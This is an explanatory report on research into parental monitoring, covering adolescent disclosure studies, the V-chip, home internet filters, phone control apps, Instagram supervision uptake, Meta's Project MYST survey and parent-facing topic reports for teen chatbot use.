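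Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, used the same method and got the opposite result. They surveyed 289 adolescents every six months for a year. Those who felt more invaded than usual later told their parents less and kept more secrets, but telling and secrecy did not predict later feelings of invasion. The difference between the studies may be due to the longer interval, the different country, or chance, since both samples are small. In both studies, secretive children tended to feel invaded. It is still uncertain whether a particular child will tell a parent less because the parent has become more intrusive.

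Parents may not realize they are intruding. Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues suggest parents more often assume that information about their child belongs to them, or to parent and child together. A father who pays for his daughter's ChatGPT subscription may well think of her chats this way.

### The case for rules and questions

Critics of Stattin and Kerr argue that how much children disclose depends partly on how their parents have treated them over the years. *How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents?* sorted adolescents by how much they told their parents, hid from them and lied to them about, and found more disclosure where parents were responsive and supported their children's autonomy. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, angry reactions from parents seem to discourage disclosure.

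Liu and colleagues tried to quantify this argument. In their statistical model, warmth and rules together explain 44% of the variation in how much children disclose. Rules are linked to parents' knowledge both directly (0.25) and indirectly, through disclosure (0.11). The total link is about 0.35 for rules and 0.39 for warmth, compared with a direct link of 0.32 for disclosure. If the model is right, parents have far more influence over what they know than the original Swedish result implied. However, the model assumes that warmth and rules lead to disclosure, and parents may also find it easier to be warm toward a child who talks to them.

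Some newer Swedish data also link parents' knowledge to their own efforts. *Aspects of parent-adolescent relationship*, a study of 550 parents and their children, who were about 13 at the start, found that parents' questions, parents' rules and children's disclosure each helped predict how much parents knew.

The best evidence that rules reduce delinquency comes from a study of 1,515 adolescents, surveyed once a year for three years from an average age of 13. Its analysis, like that of Dietvorst and colleagues, separated changes within a family from lasting differences between families. When parents increased their control, delinquency was lower the following year, and delinquency did not predict later control. Changes in how much parents asked did not predict delinquency. But parents' asking and adolescents' disclosure predicted each other within families, which conflicts with the finding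 from several countries that asking made no difference to later disclosure.

Parents' questions may help most when parents can see little of what their children do. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite an American study of early adolescents in which mothers' questions were related to falling delinquency among children who spent a lot of time unsupervised, and among those who doubted that their parents had a right to set rules. Both groups are at higher risk, and the second might be expected to resent questions the most. The study measured how much the children thought their mothers asked, and the researchers modeled the effect in one direction only.

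It is harder to show that monitoring works better at younger ages. Liu and colleagues found that the link between each source and parents' knowledge did not vary significantly with age. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Swedish study of friendships in which rules about keeping parents informed were associated, for older adolescents, with choosing less delinquent friends and, for younger ones, with choosing more delinquent friends. That is roughly the opposite of what Geurts and colleagues found for rules about social media.

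Rules can also help and harm the same child. In another Swedish study described in that history, rules predicted less norm-breaking but also lower self-esteem. A parent who judged the rules only by the child's behavior could miss the lower self-esteem for some time. More restrictive monitoring made adolescents feel overcontrolled, which predicted more norm-breaking and more symptoms of depression.

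### What a monitoring tool might cost

If children tell their parents less when they feel watched, a tool that reports on their chatbot conversations could reduce what parents know overall. As an invented example, suppose a girl has 100 worries in a year that her mother would want to hear about. She tells her mother about 40 of them and types 30 into a chatbot, and a conversation report passes on half of those 30. If telling and typing are unrelated, the mother has already heard about 6 of the 15 worries in the report. The other 9 are new to her, which brings her total to 49.

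If the girl resents the reports and tells her mother about only 25 worries, the mother learns of about 11 more from the reports. That makes 36, fewer than she knew of before she had the tool. The girl would have to tell her about roughly 29 for the mother to know of as many as before. The loss can outweigh the gain because the reports cover only what the girl types into one account, while she may also tell her mother less about school, friends and everything else. If she moves to an account that her mother can't see, the reports will contain less too.

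On these numbers, disclosure would have to fall by more than a quarter to cancel the gain. Dietvorst and colleagues found a link of 0.11 in their conventional analysis, which suggests that a modest rise in felt invasion would have a smaller effect than that. Parents who read every chat might provoke a stronger reaction, especially about matters that teenagers consider personal. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that adolescents resist monitoring of such matters more, and that they see high levels of parental control as intrusive and as a sign that they matter less to their parents.

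In a survey of 3,349 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 15, however, those whose parents monitored them more also trusted their parents more (Ying, Ma and colleagues, 2015, *Parental Monitoring, Parent-Adolescent Communication, and Adolescents’ Trust in Their Parents in China*). The survey was done only once, so it can't rule out that trusting children are easier to monitor, but the result is a reason not to assume that all monitoring feels like spying.

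Children may also disclose little about the subjects that matter most, so monitoring would not reduce that disclosure much. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. A parent could learn something from an alert about suicide that the child was never going to mention. The case for a weekly report on ordinary chats is weaker, because it intrudes more often and much of its content is less urgent.

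The studies of privacy invasion did not involve chatbots, so they can't settle how these tools affect disclosure. Their questions were mostly about friends, school and free time, and they measured invasion by how intrusive the child thought the parents were. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall treat it as an open question whether adolescents experience even tracking apps as an invasion. Teenagers' reviews of monitoring apps and students' reactions to school scanning show how some of them feel about being monitored, but not what they have stopped telling their parents.

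A randomized trial could measure the effect directly. Researchers could link the accounts of several hundred families and send conversation reports to half of the parents immediately and to the other half after six months. They would ask the children in confidence what had worried them, what they had told their parents and whether they had opened another account. They would then check how much of this the parents knew. Counting only how many reports the parents opened would miss the conversations that no longer took place.

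## The V-chip, home internet filters and phone control apps

Parents usually have to enforce their own rules by watching, asking or checking. Technical controls appeal to them because they choose a setting once and the device enforces it from then on, even when no adult is in the room. New televisions in the United States have included one such control, the V-chip, since 2000. Home internet filters and control apps for children's phones apply the same idea to newer media.

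### The V-chip

The V-chip blocks television programs according to their ratings. *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2011) explains that the broadcaster sends a code with the program's rating, such as TV-PG or TV-14, often with a letter for violence, sex, coarse language or suggestive dialogue. The parent uses the remote control to enter a password and choose which ratings to block. News and sports had no ratings, so the chip did not block them. In 2000 NBC left out the letters, so a parent who had blocked only the letter for violence would still have received NBC's violent programs.

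Few parents who had a V-chip used it. *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) describes an experiment in Philadelphia in which researchers gave V-chip televisions to 110 families with a child aged 7 to 10 and followed them for a year without telling them what the study was about. Seventy-seven families never tried the chip, 10 tried it but couldn't get it to work, and 14 got it working but later turned it off. The other nine (8%) had it on at the end of the year.

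The design was partly to blame. Parents had to work through at least five menus, which disappeared if they were slow, and then lock their choices with a password. Several families missed the last step and didn't know their chip was blocking nothing. More than a third of the families said their television couldn't block programs by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. But among parents who never tried the chip, 32% said they didn't need it and another 23% trusted their children to choose well.

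Training helped a little, if at all. The researchers had randomly chosen 58 of the families for a lesson in programming the chip and an explanation of the ratings. Of these, 36% tried the chip, compared with 23% of the other 52. Jordan and Woodard call this difference significant, but a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. After a year, six of the trained families and three of the others had the chip on.

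National surveys found much the same. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reported that 40% of American parents owned a set with a V-chip, but only 47% of those owners knew it. Of those who knew, 36% had programmed it, which works out to 17% of owners, or 7% of all parents. In the same survey, 56% of parents had used the TV ratings to decide what their children could watch. The foundation's Victoria Rideout told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that parents hadn't heard of the chip because "no one stands to profit from it".

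Awareness did not improve as V-chips spread to more homes. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children & Media* (2007) surveyed 1,008 parents, and according to the Associated Press (Fram, 2007), only about four in ten V-chip owners knew they had one. Nearly half of those, or less than a fifth of all owners, had used it. Some parents would also have struggled to program it sensibly. In Kaiser figures that Figliola cites, 28% of parents with children aged 2 to 6 knew that TV-Y7 meant a program was for children 7 and older, and 13% thought it meant the opposite. Some parents thought FV, the label for fantasy violence, meant "family viewing".

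To remove the technical obstacles, Jordan and Woodard's team also visited 28 families, programmed the chip as the parents wished, and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers gave the chip a median score of 8 out of 10, and 16 of them said they would very likely keep using it. But it hardly changed what the children watched, because most parents blocked only programs rated TV-14 or TV-MA (for adults), and these seldom included the children's favorites. The mothers valued it mainly as protection against something nasty a child might come across while changing channels. A child set on seeing a blocked program could usually try a television in another room, since the average family had four.

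### Filters on the home connection

An internet filter blocks web pages by category or keyword. Britain's major internet providers switch filters on by default for new customers, which largely avoids the V-chip's problem of parents who never find the menu. Uptake has been much lower for social media companies' supervision tools, which parents must turn on. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, lists four other weaknesses of filters that persist despite better technology: filters miss obscene material, they block harmless material, children can get around them, and some of the devices a child uses have no filter.

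Two papers by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute examine whether teenagers in homes with filters see less of what the filters are meant to block. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017) analyzed interviews with 515 British teenagers aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. About a quarter of the caregivers didn't know whether they had a filter. Among the rest, 24 of 108 teenagers with a filter at home (22%) reported at least one bad experience online in the past year, compared with 38 of 264 without one (14%). The rate was higher in homes with filters, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). The researchers also expected filters to work less well for teenagers who knew how to disable them, but the data did not support this.

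This is weak evidence about whether filters do what they are built to do. The seven bad experiences included having a password stolen, being cheated out of money and being contacted by a stranger, and a filter for unsuitable websites would probably not stop any of these. Only ten teenagers in the comparison had seen sexual content that made them uncomfortable, five with a filter at home and five without. Przybylski and Nash also relied on what teenagers were willing to tell an adult interviewer.

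In their next paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash began with data on 13,176 pairs of caregivers and children aged 11 to 16, from a 2010 survey of 25 European countries. They then surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, and a caregiver of each. They preregistered the British study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data so that they could not later pick whichever comparison gave the neatest result. They predicted that filters would reduce exposure to sexual material.

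In the European data, children in homes with filters had seen less sexual material. The filters accounted for under 0.5% of the variation in whether a child had seen any, which is about as small as the average effect of parents' restrictions on media use. Because a percentage of variation is hard to picture, Przybylski and Nash borrowed a measure from medicine, the number of patients who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. They calculated how many households must use a filter for one child to avoid an exposure.

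### From percentages to households

Of the 10,014 children without a filter at home, for example, 1,737 (17.3%) had seen images or video of someone naked in the past year. Of the 3,162 with a filter, 367 (11.6%) had. If the filters caused all of this 5.7 percentage point difference, installing them would spare one child from seeing such material for roughly every 17 homes.

So in a typical group of 17 homes without filters, three children would see nudity in a year. If all 17 homes had filters, two children still would. The other 14 would see none either way.

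The table repeats the calculation for each kind of material. The last column shows how many households would be needed if a filter blocked everything, which is 100 divided by the percentage of children exposed without one.

| Material seen in the past year | No filter | Filter | Difference in points | Households per child spared | Households with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 5.7 | 17 | 6 |
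| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 4.2 | 24 | 8 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 3.8 | 26 | 8 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.3 | 77 | 27 |

Przybylski and Nash would call filters useful in practice only if fewer than 10 households had to use one to spare one child, and filters did not meet that standard for any kind of material. But the standard is too harsh for rare material. Even a perfect filter would have to be used in 27 households to spare one child from violent pornography, because so few children came across it. Whether 17 households is a lot also depends on the price and drawbacks of filtering. That number would be poor for a drug with serious side effects, but may be acceptable for a free setting that rarely blocks anything a child needs.

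The benefit is probably smaller than the table implies, because the comparison did not adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), while 16-year-olds were more than four times as likely to have seen nudity. Even a useless filter would look protective, because children with filters tended to be younger. If the sample had equal numbers of children at each age, the age difference alone would produce a gap of about two points for nudity. Removing it would leave less than four points, and the number of households would rise from 17 to between 25 and 30.

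In the British study, 39% of teenagers with a filter at home had seen at least one of the four kinds of sexual material in the past six months, the same share as those without one. Violent pornography had been seen by 13.6% of teenagers with filters and 7.0% of those without, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

Przybylski and Nash call this "conclusive evidence" that filters were not effective, which is too strong. For nudity, the figure was 36.2% without a filter and 32.3% with one, a difference of 3.9 points. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with one as large as in the European data. The study still makes a large benefit unlikely for 14- and 15-year-olds, who can get online in many places besides home. Filters may have been more effective when a family had one computer. In *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*,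 Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which control software on the home computer was associated with 65% lower odds of unwanted exposure to sexual material.

Parents have to weigh any benefit of filters against what they block by mistake. A filter that is strict about sex may also stop a teenager from reading about contraception. Przybylski and Nash point out that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender teenagers rely particularly on the internet for information about health and relationships. Neither paper measured how often filters blocked such information.

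### Apps on the child's phone

Phones made supervision harder, because a child could go online almost anywhere. Software companies responded with apps that run on the child's phone and send information to the parent's. Wisniewski and colleagues installed 75 Android apps in spring 2016 and recorded what each could do. They found 42 features, such as blocking websites or logging calls, which appeared 382 times across the apps.

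Of those 382 instances, 89% gave control to parents. Monitoring made up 44% and restriction 43%. Features that helped teenagers manage their own behavior made up only 11%, and many of these were buttons for getting help in an emergency. Most monitoring features showed parents everything, including the text of each message. Hardly any showed only a summary, such as the number of messages sent, which would have left teenagers more privacy.

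Almost none of the apps had features that encouraged parents and teenagers to talk. Only SafeKiddo let a teenager ask for more time or for access to a blocked app, and let the parent answer. Some companies seemed proud that teenagers disliked their products. TeenSafe's maker told prospective customers that its bad reviews came from children and were "proof that TeenSafe works".

For a later paper, *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues collected 29,272 reviews from Google's app store and used phrases such as "my mom" to identify 736 written by children. The children, aged 8 to 19, reviewed 37 apps, and 76% of them gave the lowest rating, one star. Their average rating was 1.8 stars, compared with 3.7 for the other reviewers, most of whom were presumably parents. The children's most common complaint was that the apps were too restrictive, followed by invasion of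 privacy. Some blamed their parents for installing software instead of talking to them.

The 76% does not measure how many children dislike these apps, because people tend to write reviews when they feel strongly. One app also accounted for 29% of the children's reviews. About a fifth of the reviews gave three stars or more, and these children said that the apps helped them control unhealthy habits, kept them or their siblings safe, or let them negotiate more freedom.

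Neither the feature count nor the reviews show whether the apps keep children safe. *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, by Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from a survey of 215 American parents, each paired with a teenager aged 13 to 17. The researchers asked how often parents used technology to monitor the teenager's messages and apps, and whether the teenager had experienced harassment, sexual solicitation, explicit content or misuse of personal information online.

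The odds that parents used the technology doubled with each step up a five-point scale of how often their teenagers said they had these experiences. Parents who gave their children less independence were also more likely to use it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that parental control "does not equate to teen safety" and raise the possibility that the apps do more harm than good.

### How worry can make a useful tool look harmful

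The survey can't establish that the monitoring caused the bad experiences, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it more likely that the bad experiences prompted the monitoring. The same explanation could account for the British teenagers who had filters at home but saw more violent pornography, since some of their parents may have turned the filter on after finding it.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers have had serious trouble online. The parents of 80 of them install an app, and so do the parents of 80 of the other 800. Without an app, a teenager who has had trouble has a 50% chance of more trouble in the next year, and any other teenager has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the app cuts that chance by a quarter for every teenager who has it.

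| | Had trouble before | No trouble before | Trouble in the next year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App (160 teenagers) | 80 | 80 | 30 + 6 = 36 | 22.5% |
| No app (840 teenagers) | 120 | 720 | 60 + 72 = 132 | 15.7% |

The app prevented trouble for 12 of the 160 teenagers, since 48 of them would have had trouble without it. But there was still more trouble among the teenagers with the app, because half of them had already been in trouble, compared with one in seven of the others. A researcher who compared the two rows might therefore wrongly conclude that the app was harmful.

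Ghosh and colleagues' findings complicate this explanation. If parents were reacting to trouble, what they believed had happened should have predicted whether they monitored, but only the teenagers' own reports did. Parents may have reacted to vaguer signs, such as a child who came home upset and wouldn't say why. Or controlling parents may both monitor more and have teenagers who get into more trouble, for reasons unrelated to the app. A single survey can't separate these possibilities.

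An experiment could test whether these tools protect children. The Philadelphia researchers gave out televisions at random, but they measured whether parents used the V-chip, not whether it protected anyone. Przybylski and Nash call for randomized trials of filters. A trial could vary the internet providers' default setting, so that half of a group of new customers would start with the filter on and the other half with it off.

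### When controls are worth having

The case for controls is strongest for young children. They have fewer ways around a block, are more likely to accept it, and have less need for the information it might cut off. The evidence that rules about social media help is thin, and it concerns children up to about 12. For a 7-year-old who might land on a horror film while looking for cartoons, a blocked channel does most of what a parent wants.

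Controls also work better on decisions that software can detect without understanding anything, such as whether to install an app. In the Newsweek essay *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) describes how her daughter, then about 7, was playing a marble game on a tablet when an advertisement offered her an AI friend. The girl tapped the download button, the tablet sent an approval request to Redeker's phone, and the girl came upstairs to ask. She explained that she could tell the app about her day when her mother wasn't around.

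Redeker refused, explaining that the app was a computer pretending to be a friend and would try to keep her daughter talking. The control stopped the download, and the request also showed Redeker something she didn't know about what her daughter wanted, at a moment when they could discuss it. This is one family's story, told by a parent who has since founded an online platform for parents. It doesn't show how often such requests lead to a conversation instead of a quick tap on "approve". Redeker thought the controls had failed in other ways, and took the tablets away. The advertisement had appeared inside a game she had approved.

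Researchers have built tools that make such conversations more likely. Wisniewski and colleagues describe We-Choose, a prototype with which parents and children aged 6 to 8 set restrictions together. Families enjoyed the process more, and parents learned what their children considered inappropriate. With another prototype, FamiLync, parents and teenagers worked together to limit their phone use, which fell significantly. Both tools use restrictions to prompt active mediation, which commercial apps of the time almost never did.

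### Why a filter for web pages fits a chatbot poorly

The V-chip worked because a television program was finished before it was broadcast. Someone could watch it, rate it and attach the code, and every household then received the same program with the same label. Web filters similarly depend on pages that stay the same long enough for someone to classify them. A chatbot writes its reply after the child asks the question. As Driscoll and colleagues observe, its output is not tied to a fixed website, app or video, so none of its replies can be rated in advance. The V-chip had the same problem with live television, and Figliola notes that it could not have blocked the live broadcasts that caused scandals at the time.

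Filtering by address doesn't help either, because the same ChatGPT page can give a 13-year-old help with fractions and, ten minutes later, advice on skipping meals. A parent who blocks the page, or uses a control that turns the chatbot off, also blocks the help with fractions.

A finer filter has to judge the conversation itself, and the meaning of a message is often unclear from its words alone. "How long can a person go without food?" could come from a child studying polar explorers or from a girl who has stopped eating. A filter strict enough to block the girl's question will sometimes block the student's too. Overblocking is an old problem with filters, but more is at stake here because the filter may also refuse a frightened teenager who has nobody else to ask.

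Some dangers appear only across many messages, so a filter that checks one message at a time will miss them. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025), specialists in child development read real conversations between young people and AI characters and looked for patterns such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. A filter shouldn't block a boy's message telling a chatbot good night, but a parent would want to know if he had sent one every night for three months and stopped seeing his friends.

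AI companies now screen chats with classifiers, software that analyzes a whole conversation and can do better than a list of banned words. However, classifiers are harder for a parent to check. A mother who blocked TV-14 could look up what the rating meant and which programs carried it, but she can't find out in advance which of her son's conversations a classifier will stop, and she will get no alert if it misses one.

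## Instagram's supervision tools and Meta's internal survey

Social media companies have built supervision into their services by linking a teenager's account to a parent's. Instagram's version resembles ChatGPT's linked accounts and has been running longer. Lawsuits against Meta, Instagram's owner, have revealed some of what the company knew about how well Instagram's supervision tools worked.

### What a supervising parent can see and do

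Supervision begins when a teenager accepts a parent's invitation. Since May 2026 a single invitation has covered Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the virtual reality service Horizon, according to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026).

Meta tells parents that they can see a teenager's followers, the accounts the teenager follows or has blocked, and how much time the teenager spends on Instagram. They can also see the general interests that shape the teenager's recommendations and the topics the teenager has raised with Meta's chatbot. The list does not include the text of private messages, which most of the phone apps that Wisniewski and colleagues examined in 2016 did show. Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms* that teenagers learn that a parent can view their general interests.

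A parent can set a daily time limit, and the teenager can ask for more time. If a teenager under 16 wants to loosen a protective setting, for example by making a private account public, the parent gets a request to approve or refuse.

Snapchat and the chat service Discord each have a similar tool called Family Center. Snapchat's also requires both parent and child to opt in, according to Michigan Public (2022). It shows parents whom their child has recently contacted but not what they said, and parents can use it to turn off the app's chatbot.

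### How many families have enrolled

By the end of 2022, the year Meta introduced supervision, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had it switched on, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post for *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*. In a passage that Social Media Today quotes, they also said that only a single-digit percentage of the parents in those families had changed any of their child's settings. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one teenager in 100 had a parent who had used supervision to change a setting.

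After a hearing on child safety in January 2024, US senators asked several social media companies in writing how many teenagers had accounts linked to a parent's. Snap's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024) and Discord's *Questions for the Record* (2024) gave numbers. In the table, the number of American teenagers on Discord comes from The Hill.

| Service | Date | Teenagers linked to a parent | Share of teenagers on the service |
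|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | End of 2022 | Not disclosed | Under 10% |
| Snapchat | February 2024 | About 400,000 | About 0.7% of daily users aged 13 to 17 |
| Discord | February 2024 | 15,500 | At most 0.6% of monthly US users under 18 |

Discord's tool was only about six months old at the time. Snap's numbers are a little odd because it counted only 200,000 parents, one for every two teenagers, but even a large error would leave the share very low.

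Meta (2024) answered the same question without giving an enrollment figure. It told the senators that over 90% of the parents and teenagers who used supervision still had it 30 days later. This shows that few families quit in the first month, but not what share of all families had enrolled.

Meta had publicized a similar figure in December 2021, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote a blog post about Take a Break, a reminder that teenagers could set to prompt them to leave the app. He wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. In internal documents, the share of teenagers who used the feature was 1.8%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*. If 90% of those teenagers kept the reminders on, that would be about 16 in every 1,000 teenagers.

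Mosseri admitted to a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026 that Meta had not disclosed the low uptake. He also could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage of teenagers' accounts with parental controls turned on, according to The New Indian Express's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool while omitting it was barely used* (2026).

In May 2026 Meta announced that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year. Again it gave no starting figure, so the share of teenagers with a supervising parent could now be about 4%, if it was 2% before, or about 20%, if it was 10%.

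In the invented example of 1,000 teenagers who needed a guardian's help, alerts helped 125 when half of the families had switched them on. If only 10% had and nothing else changed, alerts would help 25. At Snapchat's rate, they would help about two.

### Why families don't enroll

Some parents have probably never heard of these tools, just as most V-chip owners didn't know they had one. Others may find them too much work. Meta conceded to the senators that supervising all the apps a teenager uses can be hard, and argued that app stores should ask parents to approve each download instead. That would be simpler for parents, but it would move much of the responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google.

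Unlike the V-chip, supervision needs the child's agreement. A girl who is messaging an adult stranger has a good reason to decline the invitation, or to accept it and use a second account. In a survey by ParentsTogether Action (2023), an American campaign group, 45% of parents worried that their child had a secret social media account. Dropping the consent requirement might raise enrollment, but it might also lead children to hide more, since the Dutch and Chinese studies of privacy found that children who feel their parents intrude tend to be more secretive.

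Parents who don't enroll may be supervising in other ways that Meta's enrollment figures don't count, such as looking through a child's phone every evening. In the same survey, 42% of parents spent time every day monitoring their children's social media use, and a third used parental controls "religiously". The group that ran the survey campaigns for stricter regulation, so it may have attracted unusually worried parents.

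It is unclear whether the families who enroll in supervision are those who need it least. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), parents whose children had less screen time were more likely to have installed parental controls. Careful families may be more likely to install controls, or the controls may reduce screen time. But Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist testifying about Meta's own research, told a New Mexico jury that teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media were more likely to have parents who were trying to supervise them.

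Both findings could be true, because installing a control once is different from arguing about the phone every night. Neither finding is specifically about Instagram's tool. Because enrollment requires consent, families in which parent and child already get along are probably more likely to enroll.

### Project MYST

The research Lembke described was Project MYST, short for Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends. Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*. Meta did not publish the results, but lawyers obtained them and used them in two trials in February 2026, one in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and one in Los Angeles.

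The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a young woman known in court as Kaley, accused Meta and YouTube of harming her with addictive products. Meta argued that her mental health problems had several causes, including difficulties at home, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). It therefore mattered whether parents could have prevented the harm, and Kaley's lawyer used the survey to argue that the companies were responsible rather than the parents.

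The survey asked about parental supervision and "attentiveness", the researchers' term for how well teenagers tracked and controlled their social media use. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by The American Bazaar, that "parental and household factors have little association with teens’ reported levels of attentiveness". They found no association whether parents or teenagers reported the supervision. Teenagers who had been through stressful events had more trouble moderating their use.

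Meta's lawyers answered that the survey had measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted. Mosseri testified that he remembered nothing specific about the project except its name, although one document seemed to show he had approved it. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube liable, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). The verdict concerned the design of the companies' products, so it does not settle how to interpret the survey.

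Meta's lawyers were right that the survey measured something narrow. A mother may be unable to make her son more aware of how long he scrolls but still notice that a stranger has started following him. The reported findings do not cover that kind of danger.

The survey was also a weak test of Instagram's tool. It counted both household rules and software as "supervision." If fewer than 10% of teenagers still had Instagram supervision when the survey took place, the tool could have helped those teenagers without making much difference to the overall result.

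Small effects would have been hard to detect even for supervision in general. With 1,000 families, chance alone can easily produce correlations between about -0.06 and 0.06. Collier and colleagues' analysis found an average correlation of -0.06 between parents' restrictions and children's outcomes, and a survey of this size would miss a true correlation that small about half the time. Finding no association is therefore compatible with the modest benefit that earlier research would predict, though it makes a large benefit less likely.

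Lembke's testimony suggests another reason for caution because, as with monitoring apps, a survey can hide the benefit of supervision if parents step in when a teenager is already in trouble. She drew a different lesson herself, telling the jury that parents "are doing their best" and that it is very hard to get addicted children off these platforms. New Mexico was paying her as an expert witness, but her account of worried parents fits the findings of earlier monitoring studies.

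So the survey is weaker evidence against supervision than the lawyers' use of it implied. But other companies had little evidence that supervision works. When the senators asked for research on whether parental controls worked, Snap listed focus groups, advice from experts, and surveys of what families thought about safety. Discord described the accuracy of its software for detecting images of child abuse. Neither company cited a study of whether teenagers were safer after a parent linked an account.

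### Protections that are on by default

In September 2024 Meta began automatically moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which have protective settings on by default. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), Meta promised that these accounts would be private, with strict limits on messages and sensitive content. It also promised that the app would send teenagers a notification to leave after 60 minutes and mute notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

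Defaults reach far more teenagers than tools that families must find and turn on. Meta reported that 99% of teenagers whose accounts started on the stricter setting for sensitive content still had it a year later. Take a Break, which teenagers had to turn on themselves, reached 1.8% of teenagers. Meta turned it on by default in late 2024, almost three years after launching it, and Mosseri told the Oakland jury he wished Meta had fixed it sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety trial* (2026).

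A safety setting may not work even when it stays on. The *Broken Promises* report came from the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, the former Meta employee and whistleblower Arturo Béjar, and several nonprofits, some of them founded by parents whose children had died. The researchers evaluated 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers. They judged that most were ineffective or no longer available and that only eight worked as intended without limitations, according to the Associated Press' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025).

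Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" and told the Associated Press that the researchers had misstated how its tools work and how millions of parents and teenagers use them. The groups behind the report are critics of Meta, but others can test the specific features they criticize. The count of eight out of 47 is less useful as a measure of danger, because it gives a minor feature the same weight as one that keeps strangers from sending messages.

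Meta also disputed a second test, in which young people used Teen Accounts and recorded what they saw. It told Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, whose article the Star Tribune reprinted, that the testers were biased and had flagged just 61 items as sensitive, less than 0.3% of the content they would have seen. At a rate of 0.3%, a teenager who scrolled past 300 posts a day would still see about one such item daily.

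According to Meta, teenagers under 16 with Teen Accounts need a parent's permission to loosen the default settings. Rodgers (2025) explains in *Setting the scene*, a guide for Meta, that a parent must have supervision switched on to give that permission. Some of the recent growth in enrollment may therefore come from 14-year-olds who asked a parent to enroll because they wanted fewer restrictions.

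Under this arrangement, the child of a busy or uninterested parent also keeps the strictest settings by default, because only a parent can loosen them. A tool that families must turn on would give that child no protection. The default protects less when a parent ends arguments by approving every request. ChatGPT's filter for sensitive content has the same weakness, because a parent can turn it off even though a teenager can't.

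Meta agreed to extend this approach in August 2026, in a settlement with 52 attorneys general that still needed court approval. Meta (2026) promised a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which teenagers could turn off only with a parent's permission, and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m. It would also encourage parents to set up supervision and notify them when a teenager links a second account. Direct messages would be exempt from both the time limit and the night block, so teenagers could still message strangers overnight. An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance each year for five years.

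## Topic lists and weekly reports from Meta AI and Character.AI

Parents who enroll in Instagram's supervision can see which topics their teenager has raised with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, but none of the messages. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, sent parents weekly reports of how long their child had spent with each character, also without the messages. Both kinds of report protect a child's privacy much better than a full transcript would, but guardians have to guess much of what was said.

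### Meta AI's topic list

Meta introduced its topic list in April 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and planned to offer it worldwide within weeks, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. Parents can open a tab called Insights to see the topics their teenager has asked Meta AI about in a particular app over the past seven days. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended the list to its separate chatbot app in October.

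A parent sees at most ten of 16 possible topics at a time, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A question about photosynthesis counts as Academics, and one about an after-school snack counts as Lifestyle. If a boy asks how to cheer up a friend whose siblings ignore him, his parents see the topic Relationships.

Each topic has a list of narrower categories, but when a teenager asks about one of them, the parent sees the whole list. For Relationships, the list includes couples, families, friendships, self-identity and interactions with AI. The parents of a girl who wonders whether she is gay and of a boy who has quarreled with his brother would probably see the same list. That protects the girl's privacy, but it would also hide a more dangerous subject.

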